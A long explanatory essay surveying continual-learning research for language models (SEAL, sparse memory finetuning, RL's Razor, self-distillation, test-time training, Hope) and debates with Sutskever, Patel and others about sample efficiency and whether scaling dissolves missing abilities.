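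SEAL does nothing to prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on eight passages in a row, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse, though they didn't collapse. The outer loop also takes a lot of computation. Each trial requires fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, so one round of 750 trials took about six hours on two H100 chips. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers, but only while the model is learning to write good lists, so a company could do this part before release.

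### One new fact in 500 memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to reduce forgetting by changing very few weights at a time. Their model, built at Meta, has 1.3 billion weights. In one of its 22 layers, a memory with a million slots replaces the block that would normally process each token. Each slot holds 1,024 numbers, and the model uses only 128 slots for each token.

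Suppose the model has to learn that a podcast now releases its clips on Tuesdays.

1. A program collects 64 paraphrases of this sentence, which form one batch of training text.
2. The model reads the batch, and the program counts how often it consults each slot.
3. The program compares these counts with 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text, to find slots that matter for this fact but not for much else. It gives each slot a score:

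score = share of this batch's lookups × ln(1,001 / (1 + number of ordinary batches that use the slot))

4. A training step changes the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves every other weight alone.

A slot that helps with English grammar might get 1% of the lookups, but all 1,000 ordinary batches use it, so its score is 0.01 × ln(1,001/1,001) = 0. Another slot gets 0.1% of the lookups, but just four ordinary batches use it. Its score is 0.001 × ln(1,001/5), or about 0.005, so the program changes this slot and leaves the first unchanged. A later question about the clips will bring up many of the same slots, and their new contents will make "Tuesday" more likely.

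Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts this way, one after another, and then tested it on other general knowledge questions. Its score on these fell by 11%. Fine-tuning all the weights of an ordinary model on the same facts cut its score by 89%, and training a LoRA cut it by 71%, although neither approach taught the model more of the new facts. Part of the advantage came from using a simpler training algorithm for the memory, but the method still caused less forgetting when all three used the same algorithm.

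Which slots the researchers chose mattered, as well as how many. When they picked 500 slots by raw counts, without the comparison with ordinary text, the model learned about as much and forgot more. The main drawback is that most existing models have no such memory. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds one to pretrained models and also reports little forgetting.

The memory could also fill up. If no two facts shared a slot, 1,000 facts would change half of the million slots, and an agent that learned 20 facts a day would use them all within a few months. New facts would then have to share slots with old ones, and the published test ends too early to show how much harm this does. The test also covers only facts. Knowing which clip is good, unlike knowing which day the clips come out, is a skill, and it may not depend on a few rarely used slots.

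### Why a model forgets less when it trains on its own outputs

Another approach lets all the weights change but keeps the model's behaviour close to what it was. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained models on new tasks either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on given answers. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning had done much less damage to older skills.

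One proposed explanation for this difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning is that most tasks have many good solutions. Reinforcement learning samples answers the model already gives and strengthens the right ones, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards the answers in its training data, even when they are far from what the model would have said.

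One of their experiments used handwritten digits. When the network was shown an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. Suppose it sees a 4, and before training it says "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% and "7" 20%. Reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer, "7", and keeps the other two in proportion, giving 75% for "4" and 25% for "2". Fine-tuning on an answer sheet that always says "2" gives 100% for "2". Both networks are now always right, but the second no longer identifies the 4 as a 4.

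KL divergence measures how far each has moved:

KL = Σ new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

For the first network this is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.6) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.2) = 0.22. For the second it is ln(1/0.2) = 1.61, about seven times as far.

In the digit experiments, the divergence on the new task closely predicted how much a network would forget about an older task, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. (This figure uses the divergence from the old model to the new one, but the direction used above did nearly as well.) The fit was looser for language models, at 0.71. The researchers also fine-tuned a network on answers chosen to make the divergence as small as possible, and it forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage comes from staying close to the original outputs, and any method that does so should also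 reduce forgetting.

In these experiments, the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly. This contradicts a common explanation, which Charlie O'Neill had given Patel, that reinforcement learning preserves old skills because it changes the weights so little. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning leaves most weights untouched, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding. When they used more precise numbers, all the weights changed and the results were the same. The slot-choosing results also fit the finding about the size of weight changes, since a slot that other text rarely uses can change a lot without affecting the model's other outputs.

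The largest language model in these tests had three billion weights. The researchers say they don't know whether the rule holds for frontier models, or why a bigger shift on one task disrupts others.

### Learning from an expert's example

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and many corrections at work come without one. When Patel rewrote the model's bad paragraph, he gave it an example instead. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to learn from examples while still training on the model's own outputs. Their method, SDFT, resembles SDPO, which compares a model's predictions with and without an error message. Applied to Patel's paragraph, it would work like this:

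1. The model writes its own version of the paragraph.
2. A copy of the model, which also has Patel's version in its context window, computes how likely it would be to write each token of the model's attempt.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

Training changes the model only where Patel's example affects its predictions, rather than teaching it to reproduce his words. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a third method, OPSD, which does the same with the correct answers to mathematics problems.

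SDFT works only if the model performs better when it is shown an example. In a test on software tools, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right command 42% of the time without an example and every time with a suitable one. To test whether the model could learn new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which it couldn't have read in pretraining. Some questions tested the facts directly, and others tested them indirectly, for example by asking which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

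| Method | Direct questions, every detail right (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| Fixed weights, with the right article in context | 91 | 100 |

Plain pretraining on the articles did badly, as it had in SEAL's tests. SDFT nearly matched a model given the right article in its prompt, though that model needed no additional training. Storing the information in the weights has an advantage when nobody knows in advance which article will be needed.

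The same model also learned science questions, tool use and medicine in sequence, and kept each skill while it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began. SDFT raised a reasoning model's score on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7% by training it on final answers alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers taught the model to reason less, and its score fell to 23.5%.

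SDFT does better relative to ordinary fine-tuning as models get larger. It did worse on a three-billion-weight model, four points better at seven billion and seven points better at 14 billion, presumably because larger models make better use of an example. This is encouraging for frontier models, though three sizes are weak evidence of a trend. SDFT takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and some forgetting remains. Models also developed odd behaviours, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. *iSDFT* (2026) adds that the method treats the copy's predictions as the complete solution, when they could serve as a hint about which way to move. Treating them as the complete solution favours learning new things over keeping old ones.

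Staying close to the old model can also be a mistake when the old answer is wrong. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested this with facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Methods based on distillation, which had been the best at accumulating skills, had trouble replacing outdated facts. Ordinary reinforcement learning adapted best, though it was sensitive to errors in the reward. The version of SDFT in this comparison pulls the model towards its own previous state, so the original version may do better. But the disaster articles only added facts, so they didn't test whether a model can replace outdated ones, as an employee must when a policy changes.

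### Weights that change while the model reads

SEAL and SDFT train a model after it has read something, while test-time training changes the weights as the model reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a model that can look back at only the last 8,000 tokens of a text, so it has to store information from anything earlier in its weights. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one training step on predicting them, which adds up to 128 updates over a text of 128,000 tokens.

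An ordinary model gains little from such steps because its pretraining didn't prepare it for them. Tandon and colleagues therefore include the updates in pretraining. The model updates itself as it reads a text, and an outer loop adjusts its starting weights to make its predictions along the way as good as possible. To protect older knowledge, the method updates only the last quarter of the network's blocks, and each of those has a second part that stays fixed.

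With three billion weights, the model predicted long texts at least as well as one that could look back at the whole text, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. The computation it needs per token also stays the same however long the text is, which would solve the main problem with keeping years of experience in context. But 128,000 tokens is only about three days of what a person reads, hears and thinks, and the model has to compress everything into a fixed number of weights.

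Google's Titans design uses a similar idea inside a layer. Instead of a growing cache of keys and values, it has a small network M. As the model reads, it trains M to return the value v when given the key k, by reducing the error ‖M(k) − v‖². *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends this in a model called Hope. Hope's memory networks also learn to produce their own keys, values and learning rates, so the model partly controls how it learns.

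Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to patients who can't form new long-term memories. In these models, attention changes with every token, but the blocks that hold lasting knowledge don't change after training. Their model, Hope, adds blocks that update at speeds in between. If one block updates every 500 tokens and another every 50,000, the slow one may keep a lesson that the fast one has overwritten. The brain is thought to store memories in two stages. The researchers say they worked only on the first, which happens during or soon after learning, and they left out the overnight stage that interested Karpathy.

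In one test, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context window. A Llama 3 model using in-context learning lost most of its ability to translate them when it had to learn the two in sequence. Hope with three extra memory levels did almost as well in sequence as the Llama model had done on one language at a time. Another version of Hope, fine-tuned for the task, could answer questions about facts scattered through texts of up to 10 million tokens.

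Compression makes exact details harder to retrieve, however. When small models trained from scratch had to find one of many labelled items in 16,000 tokens, an ordinary model succeeded 61% of the time and Hope only 15%. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention also reached 61%. An agent would still need attention or a saved file to retrieve an exact invoice number.

By default, the weight changes from test-time training don't last beyond the session either. Behrouz and colleagues class test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the model learns disappears with the context. In one version of Hope, a block also returns to its starting state when its context ends. A company could save the changed weights for the next session, but it would then face all the problems of forgetting over months of use.

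### Which problems researchers misjudged

Besides forgetting, a network that keeps training can lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause involves a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training changes the unit's weights so much that every input comes out negative, small changes to those weights no longer affect the output, so the training algorithm stops adjusting them and the unit keeps outputting zero. Continual backpropagation, which Sutton hopes to combine with learned step sizes, addresses this by regularly replacing the least useful units with new random ones.

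In his May 2026 essay, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that the field spent too much effort on forgetting and loss of plasticity. Researchers mostly studied small networks on long series of tasks. Larger networks forget less, partly because different tasks change different weights, and pretraining helps more as models grow. Common techniques such as normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a moderate range, also preserve plasticity. Some researchers think the loss of plasticity is partly an artefact of experiments that switch abruptly from one task to the next.

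Lampinen's best evidence is that large models survive several different stages of training. This is convincing for a few long stages with huge, varied datasets. It is weaker for an agent that takes a training step after every correction, because 1,000 small, narrow updates severely damaged the model in the Meta experiment. That model was small, and a frontier model would probably be damaged less, but none of these papers tests one.

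Lampinen considers cumulative learning the bigger unsolved problem. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently as that experience should allow. They can often learn a new task in context, but there is no general method for carrying what they learned into other contexts.

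SEAL and the test-time training model partly address this, because their outer loops make them better learners, but that improvement happens before release. None of the experiments described here measures whether an agent learns its hundredth lesson on the job faster than its first.

Lampinen sees two ways forward. Combining notes, retrieval and distillation may be enough, and cost may be the only obstacle to doing so. Otherwise, researchers may have to remove the sharp line between what a model learns in context and what it learns in its weights, since the brain's memory systems overlap across timescales. Hope is an early attempt at the second approach. Hou and colleagues describe a similar shift in the field, from studying forgetting in a single model to deciding where a whole system should keep each thing it learns. Lampinen also warns that continual learning may not be necessary for every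 goal, since a model can make discoveries in a new field even if it learns the field less efficiently than a mathematician would.

### How close the methods come to learning a job

Patel had asked for an AI that gets better at a job over six months from occasional feedback. The published tests are much smaller:

| Method | Largest model (weights) | What it learned | Longest series |
|---|---|---|---|
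| SEAL | 7 billion | Facts, settings for puzzles | 8 passages |
| Sparse memory | 1.3 billion | Facts | 1,000 facts, or 1,824 short pieces of text |
| SDFT | 14 billion | Skills and facts | 3 skills |
| Test-time training | 3 billion | The text it was reading | 128 updates |
| Hope | 8 billion | Languages, long texts | 2 languages, or 10 million tokens |

The method with the longest series of lasting updates learned only facts, and the one that handled skills best learned three. Small losses from each update also add up. If the sparse memory model lost another 11% of its remaining older knowledge with every 1,000 new facts, an agent that learned 20 facts a day would lose 44% of that knowledge in a working year of 250 days. The losses might level off, but nobody has run the experiment that long.

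Still, these results further weaken Patel's premise that there was no obvious way to build continual learning into language models. By January 2026, a single model could learn several skills in sequence and keep them, using only its own ability to learn from an example. But SDFT's examples came from experts. Shenfeld and colleagues leave to future work learning from noisy examples and ordinary user conversations, which are most of what an agent would get on the job.

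### Separate weights for each user

A method that works must also be affordable. Patel had estimated that a private version of a large model might cost over a hundred times as much per token as a shared one. A LoRA avoids much of this cost because a server can run the shared weights for everybody and add each user's small correction separately.

Storage is also manageable. A full copy of an eight-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes, so separate copies for a million users would take 16,000 terabytes. A LoRA like SEAL's would take about 170 megabytes on the same model, or 170 terabytes for a million users. The 500 memory slots that store one fact in Meta's model take about one megabyte, though Lin and colleagues didn't test separate memories for different users.

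The LoRA was also the less resource-intensive option in Meta's comparison, and the model trained with it lost most of what the test measured. But a company can detach a LoRA to restore the original model, so the loss need not be permanent. Each user's model also needs its own training runs, which adds to the cost. Lampinen expects all this to get easier as smaller models reach the performance of today's large ones.

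### Checking a model that keeps changing

According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification", not GPU time. A released model's benchmark results, integration tests, adversarial safety reviews and any outside approval all apply to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a compressed model to keep learning without changing the released file. This would make it easy to return to the approved version, but a model that has learned enough to behave differently may need new checks even if the file is unchanged.

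A company can test one model for weeks before release, but it can't do that for a million personal versions that change every night. Rare failures also become more likely over many updates. If each nightly update had a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault, a model would have about a 31% chance of at least one such fault in a year.

Privacy is another obstacle to sharing what a model learns. *RADE* (2026), which proposes a way to run language models safely, cites evidence that people can extract text the models have memorised. If a model learned from one customer's files and every customer used the same weights, another customer might be able to extract parts of those files.

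*RADE* recommends that an agent learn at different speeds. The agent would record new experience outside the weights immediately, and change the weights only for patterns that prove stable. Tests before and after each update would check that the model still does what it did before. This is close to the monthly or quarterly inspections Patel suggested. A correction he made on Monday would stay in the agent's notes for weeks before it reached the weights, so even an agent that can change its weights would depend on good notes in the meantime.

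## November 2025: Sutskever and the gap between human and machine generalization

Ilya Sutskever considers getting a model to learn enough from each example a more basic problem than letting it safely change its own weights. On 25 November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned from some cases to others that look different.

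### High scores and the returning bug

Sutskever began by asking why the economic impact of 2025's models lagged so far behind their strong performance on hard benchmarks. He gave the example of a user asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises, fixes it and introduces a second bug. When the user points out the new bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first, and the cycle can repeat.

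Sutskever offered two explanations. The first was that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded to do basic things. The second was that developers take inspiration from benchmarks when they choose tasks for reinforcement learning, perhaps without meaning to, because they want a new model to score well on release. Pretraining avoids this problem because it uses all the available text. Patel said the real reward hackers were therefore the human researchers. Training on tasks inspired by benchmarks would do little harm if skills transferred well, because a model that had mastered programming contests could also maintain an ordinary codebase.

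Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thought models resembled the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and generate variations. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered only that such people have "it". The comparison is a good warning that equal benchmark scores can hide very different abilities, but it doesn't explain where the second student's ability comes from.

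The bug example was soon out of date, since Karpathy was leaving 80% of his programming to agents by December. This doesn't refute Sutskever's argument, because a model can improve at programming either by generalising better or by being trained on more kinds of programming.

### Emotion as a value function

Sutskever also recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions are part of a person's value function, the running estimate of future reward that Sutton had explained with chess.

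If a value function estimated after 1,000 steps that an approach to a mathematics problem was hopeless, the model could learn to avoid that approach in similar cases without first submitting an answer. Patel pointed out that DeepSeek had thought such estimates might be hard to learn, because a half-finished solution can go in so many directions. Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning". In his view, a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours because she can sense from the start how badly she is doing, without an outside reward.

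This would help with the weakness that Greenblatt had called self-verification. But the brain-damage case concerns decision-making and is weak evidence about learning. Sutskever didn't think a value function was the whole answer, since a model can learn the same things without one, only more slowly.

### Why the lack of continual learning may be a symptom

Patel split the problem in two, saying that models need far more data than people do and that they are also harder to teach. Sutskever's junior researchers pick up his way of thinking from conversations and from looking at his code, without a curriculum or a checkable reward. Patel thought the second problem was closer to continual learning, and that the two problems might be related.

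A made-up job shows how. It involves 300 kinds of situation, and the boss makes four corrections a day.

- A person applies each correction to 30 similar situations. Ten corrections cover the job, which takes two and a half days.
- A model applies each correction only to the situation it came from, and needs to hear it 100 times. The job takes 30,000 corrections, or 30 working years of 250 days.

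A model that updated its weights every night and never forgot anything would still need 30 years, so continual learning in the academic sense would not be enough for Patel's video editor. But a model that generalised as well as the person could do much of the job from ten saved notes.

Sutskever nonetheless told Patel that continual learning was important. He compared his superintelligence to an eager 15-year-old who can learn any job. It would be released before it had finished learning, and its release would include a period of trial and error. Sutskever thought that wide use of such learners could bring very rapid economic growth, but he also expected companies to specialise. For example, if one company used a great deal of computing and experience to make its AI phenomenal at litigation, rivals would find it hard to catch up and would choose other fields.

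Sutskever expected an AI that learns as well as a person in "5 to 20" years, or between 2030 and 2045. He said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

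The prediction is hard to test because Sutskever didn't say what was missing. His company had raised $3 billion to investigate his ideas about how to make models generalise. He told Patel that he had many opinions on the question, but that circumstances made them hard to discuss.

### Patel's million-fold estimate

Sutskever gave no figure for the gap. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, supplied one in June 2026:

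1. A person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour.
2. From birth to adulthood, this comes to about 200 million tokens. (Eighteen years of 16 waking hours a day gives 210 million words.)
3. Developers train the best models on somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens.
4. The ratio is "close to a million fold".

The top of the range, a million, would require 200 trillion training tokens, while Llama 3's 15 trillion gives a ratio of 75,000. For basic speech, though, the gap could be larger. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a short essay by a parent of two small children, calculates that a four-year-old has heard at most 105 million words, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. It estimates that the true number is 10 to 100 times lower.

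The ratio compares only how much data people and models learn from. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has more knowledge of law, medicine and languages than any person, so some of the extra data went toward that broader knowledge. Sutskever would accept this, since he thinks a 15-year-old has much less knowledge than a model but understands it more deeply.

Patel also concludes that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, not because they learn more from each example. Greenblatt disagreed when he spoke to Patel in *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. He thought removing the last two doublings of expert-written data would make no huge difference, at least to AI research, and that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without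 it. He and a student, Jerry Han, are now running an experiment that trains models on different combinations of the best methods and the best data from each year since 2019. This should separate the effects of methods and data better than spending figures can.

### Do evolution, eyesight and size explain the gap?

Some people say that evolution was humanity's pretraining, so a fair comparison would include billions of years of it. Patel had already told Karpathy that the genome is too small for that. It holds at most 750 megabytes (three billion letters of two bits each), while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. But evolution could have specified what people find rewarding, which might matter a lot. Agent57, a game-playing program that got extra reward for reaching new situations, beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a standard set, including several that earlier programs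 had failed at.

Sutskever accepted that evolution had probably helped people a great deal with vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have given similar help. He took this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

The second objection is that Patel counted only words. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post from shortly before Patel's essay, calculates how much visual information a child receives. The eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second. Over the 200 million seconds a child is awake by age 12, this comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. Forty trillion tokens of text hold about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child has taken in about 15 times as much as the model.

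But most of that information can't be what makes people intelligent. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the post, estimated that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, yet people blind from birth are just as capable wherever sight isn't directly relevant. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who sign take in far fewer words than he had counted. This second point is less convincing, because a conversation in sign language contains as much language as a spoken one.

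In driving, the gap between human and machine experience depends on whether one counts only a teenager's driving practice or all of their waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, the 10 billion miles that Tesla owners have driven with the company's software take 333 million hours. That is 17 million times a teenager's 20 hours of practice, but only about 3,600 times the hours the teenager has spent awake since birth. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads, which at the same speed is about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

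Byrnes doesn't think this accounts for the gap. He points out that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it 18 years of games, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The post gives 60% odds that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

That leaves size. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, and people guess that the largest models have five to ten trillion weights. Larger models learn more from the same text. The scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper puts a limit on how much more:

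loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer splits computing power optimally between model size and training data, the size term is 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It would then need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel gives the factor as roughly ten.

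Companies often train small models on much more text than this rule recommends, because small models are cheap to run. These models have more to gain from added size. By the same formula, an infinitely large network could match the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 with about 1/55 of its training data, which is still more than 1,000 times what a person takes in by adulthood. If the formula holds for much larger networks, size explains part of the gap, but making current models bigger won't close it.

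### The computing in a human lifetime

People's advantage is much smaller when measured in computation. According to a report for Open Philanthropy, 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* proposes multiplying this rate by about a billion seconds, or 31 years, to compare a lifetime's learning with a training run, which gives 10²⁴ operations.

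Greenblatt told Patel that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, about as many as a brain performs in ten years. He estimated that Claude Mythos took a little over 1,000 times as many, or somewhat more than 3 × 10²⁶. The strongest models of 2026 therefore used at least 300 times as much computation as a brain does in 31 years, but up to a million times as much text as a person encounters by age 18.

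The two ratios differ because the brain performs more operations per token. Eighteen years at 10¹⁵ operations a second, divided by 200 million tokens, is about three quadrillion operations per token, though some of those operations go to seeing and moving. A model that uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 100 trillion tokens performs three trillion per token, a thousandth as many. This fits the argument in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that models can learn more from less data mostly by using more computation on each example. In one method the post describes, a model writes new documents based on related pairs in its training text. This recovered up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text.

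If somebody found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, the computing behind Mythos could train 300 such learners, or give one of them 300 lifetimes of study. Greenblatt had speculated in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that once AI is as good as top professionals, each tenfold gain in computing might bring three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a 20-fold better rank among human professionals. A 300-fold gain would then mean about 16 times as many copies, working 1.7 times as fast, with ranks improved some 1,800-fold. So a discovery of the kind Sutskever seeks might take AI well past human ability very quickly.

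All of this depends on the estimate for the brain. The Open Philanthropy report put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second at under 10%, but at that rate a lifetime would need 10³⁰ operations, far beyond any training run so far. Sutskever raised the same risk when he said that neurons may compute more than people think. A low estimate raises the question of why nobody had already built such a learner. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* quotes a sceptic who pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaStar had used about 10²³ operations by 2019. The post answers that the brain runs a different kind of algorithm from a deep network, so computing power alone would not have been enough.

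### O'Neill's reply and the two loops

In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten accepted Patel's figure but argued that "it's measuring the wrong loop". O'Neill called pretraining "grotesque", citing the gigawatts of power and thousand attempts per task used to learn one skill, but thought the resulting model mattered more.

Training is an outer loop that a company runs once for all its users. An inner loop starts when the trained model has to handle something new, and in that loop the million-fold gap can disappear. A model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, and it can use new software after reading the manual once. For an employer, it is fairer to compare people and models on this later learning, because a new employee also arrives with an education that somebody else paid for.

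Patel had already partly answered this in his essay. He wrote that even if pretraining only catches up with evolution, that doesn't explain why a pretrained model needs so much data for each further skill. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes. A model then attempts each exercise hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try it once or twice.

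They are describing different inner loops. A model learns quickly in context but loses what it learned when the session ends, while learning through further training is slow but lasts. According to 张, O'Neill said in September 2026 that a model which gets hundreds of small updates for one company's task starts to lose its general abilities, whether the updates come from fine-tuning or from distillation on its own outputs. This is worse than the short published tests of such distillation suggested. The loop works better with many users. Cursor, for example, tests an updated version of its programming model every five hours and releases it if it scores higher.

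Patel also conceded that a wasteful outer loop may not matter commercially. A hundred trillion tokens spread over a billion users is 100,000 per user, little more than the length of a novel. But a company can't share the cost of teaching a model what only that company needs to know, so the slow inner loop is a handicap there.

### Unfamiliar games and unfamiliar code

A fair test of learning speed needs tasks that neither people nor models have practised. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to provide such tasks through small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. Earlier versions of ARC used static puzzles made of coloured squares. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites models' rising scores on those puzzles as evidence that a well-prepared model can learn a new pattern from almost as few examples as a person. One commenter objected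 that even these abstract puzzles favour people, who have years of visual experience.

The post describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues measured how much such experience helps. People played a simple video game with ladders, spikes and keys. The researchers then removed clues by drawing the objects as plain blocks, hiding which surfaces a player could stand on, or turning the whole game on its side. With the main visual clues gone, people took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of under two, and their exploration became close to random. A reinforcement learning agent playing a smaller version did about as well after most of these changes as before, because it had never used the clues.

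This weakens Sutskever's argument from mathematics and programming. Video games are just as recent, and people learn them quickly largely because they already know what ladders and spikes are for. They may also learn programming quickly by reusing older knowledge. But even the players without clues kept their basic sense of space, objects and cause, so the experiment can't show how fast a person would learn without prior knowledge.

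EfficientZero V2, the successor to the Atari program that Patel had cited, does start from nothing. With about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score in 15 of 26 games, including Asterix, where it scored 62,000 points against the human 8,500. In Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, it got 100 points and people got about 70,000. An algorithm can therefore match people's use of data in games that mostly require fast reactions, and fail badly in games where prior knowledge helps, such as knowing what a clue is. Byrnes objected that programs like this also practise on huge numbers of imagined moves, which he thinks should count in a comparison with people. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil predicted that AI would be able to beat any game on the Steam store by 2027, although he expects full automation only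 around 2040.

Joining a large software project resembles many more jobs than playing an Atari game does. Greenblatt estimated that in less than an hour a model such as Mythos 5 can understand a big codebase about as well as a person does after a few weeks. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, one to two years older, might have understood it as well as a person does after the first day. He expected further gains from training models in many environments where they must work out an unfamiliar situation as they go, and he thought the gains would eventually carry over to a job as specialised as engineering at the chipmaker TSMC. Patel was less sure, because very smart people he knows are not that effective in fields they don't understand well.

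After its first hour, though, the model's understanding levels off. Greenblatt didn't think it could match someone who had worked on the same code for two years, and Patel's editors had become that kind of colleague.

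## December 2025: Did scaling dissolve earlier claims of a missing ingredient?

Sutskever wouldn't say what models lacked, and Patel said it was continual learning. People who expected AGI soon answered both by arguing that critics had named one missing ingredient after another, that larger models had acquired each of them, and that this one would probably go the same way. This argument doesn't require a theory of how models will learn on the job, but it does require that larger models really did acquire the earlier ingredients.

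### Amodei's big blob of compute

By February 2026, Dario Amodei had a list of abilities that critics had said models lacked. Critics had claimed that models could handle syntax but not meaning, and that they couldn't reason. He told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that supposed barriers often "end up kind of dissolving within the big blob of compute".

The phrase comes from a document Amodei wrote in 2017. In it, he wrote that clever techniques matter little and that progress depends on seven things: computing power, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, training time, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two matters of numerical stability. The objective can be next-token prediction or reinforcement learning. So when reinforcement learning produced models that reason, Amodei could count this as scaling, while a critic who had said that next-token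 prediction would never lead to AGI could count it as a new ingredient.

Amodei expected the pattern to continue because he thought reinforcement learning was repeating an earlier change in language models. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 began to generalise after training on a broad sample of the internet. Developers were similarly extending reinforcement learning from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. Transformer quotes Lambert as saying that if developers just keep scaling, they will get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free".

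Amodei wasn't certain. He told Patel that some barriers had been real, such as the need for data, and that continual learning might be another. In the Kantrowitz interview, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he gave a 20 to 25% chance that models would stop improving within the next two years.

### Five supposed gaps

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense with puzzles called Winograd schemas. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. At a contest in 2016 the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. GPT-2 got 71% in early 2019 without special training, and later that year another language model got 90% after researchers fine-tuned it on about 40,000 similar puzzles. Most of the improvement came from training larger models on more text.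 Some of the people behind the test later conceded that language models had beaten it, but denied that this showed common sense.

Other complaints about common sense became outdated faster. In February 2023 the psychologist Steven Pinker reported that ChatGPT couldn't say whether a woman who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m. had been alive at noon. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) points out that a month later GPT-4 fixed the failures Pinker had found.

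A second supposed gap was compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Somebody who learns the invented verb "dax" can understand "dax twice". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks had no reliable way of doing this. In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested it with SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions. After training on "jump" by itself and on many combinations of other verbs, their networks got about 1% of the combinations with "jump" right. In a separate test that required longer series of actions than those in training, they got at most 21% right.

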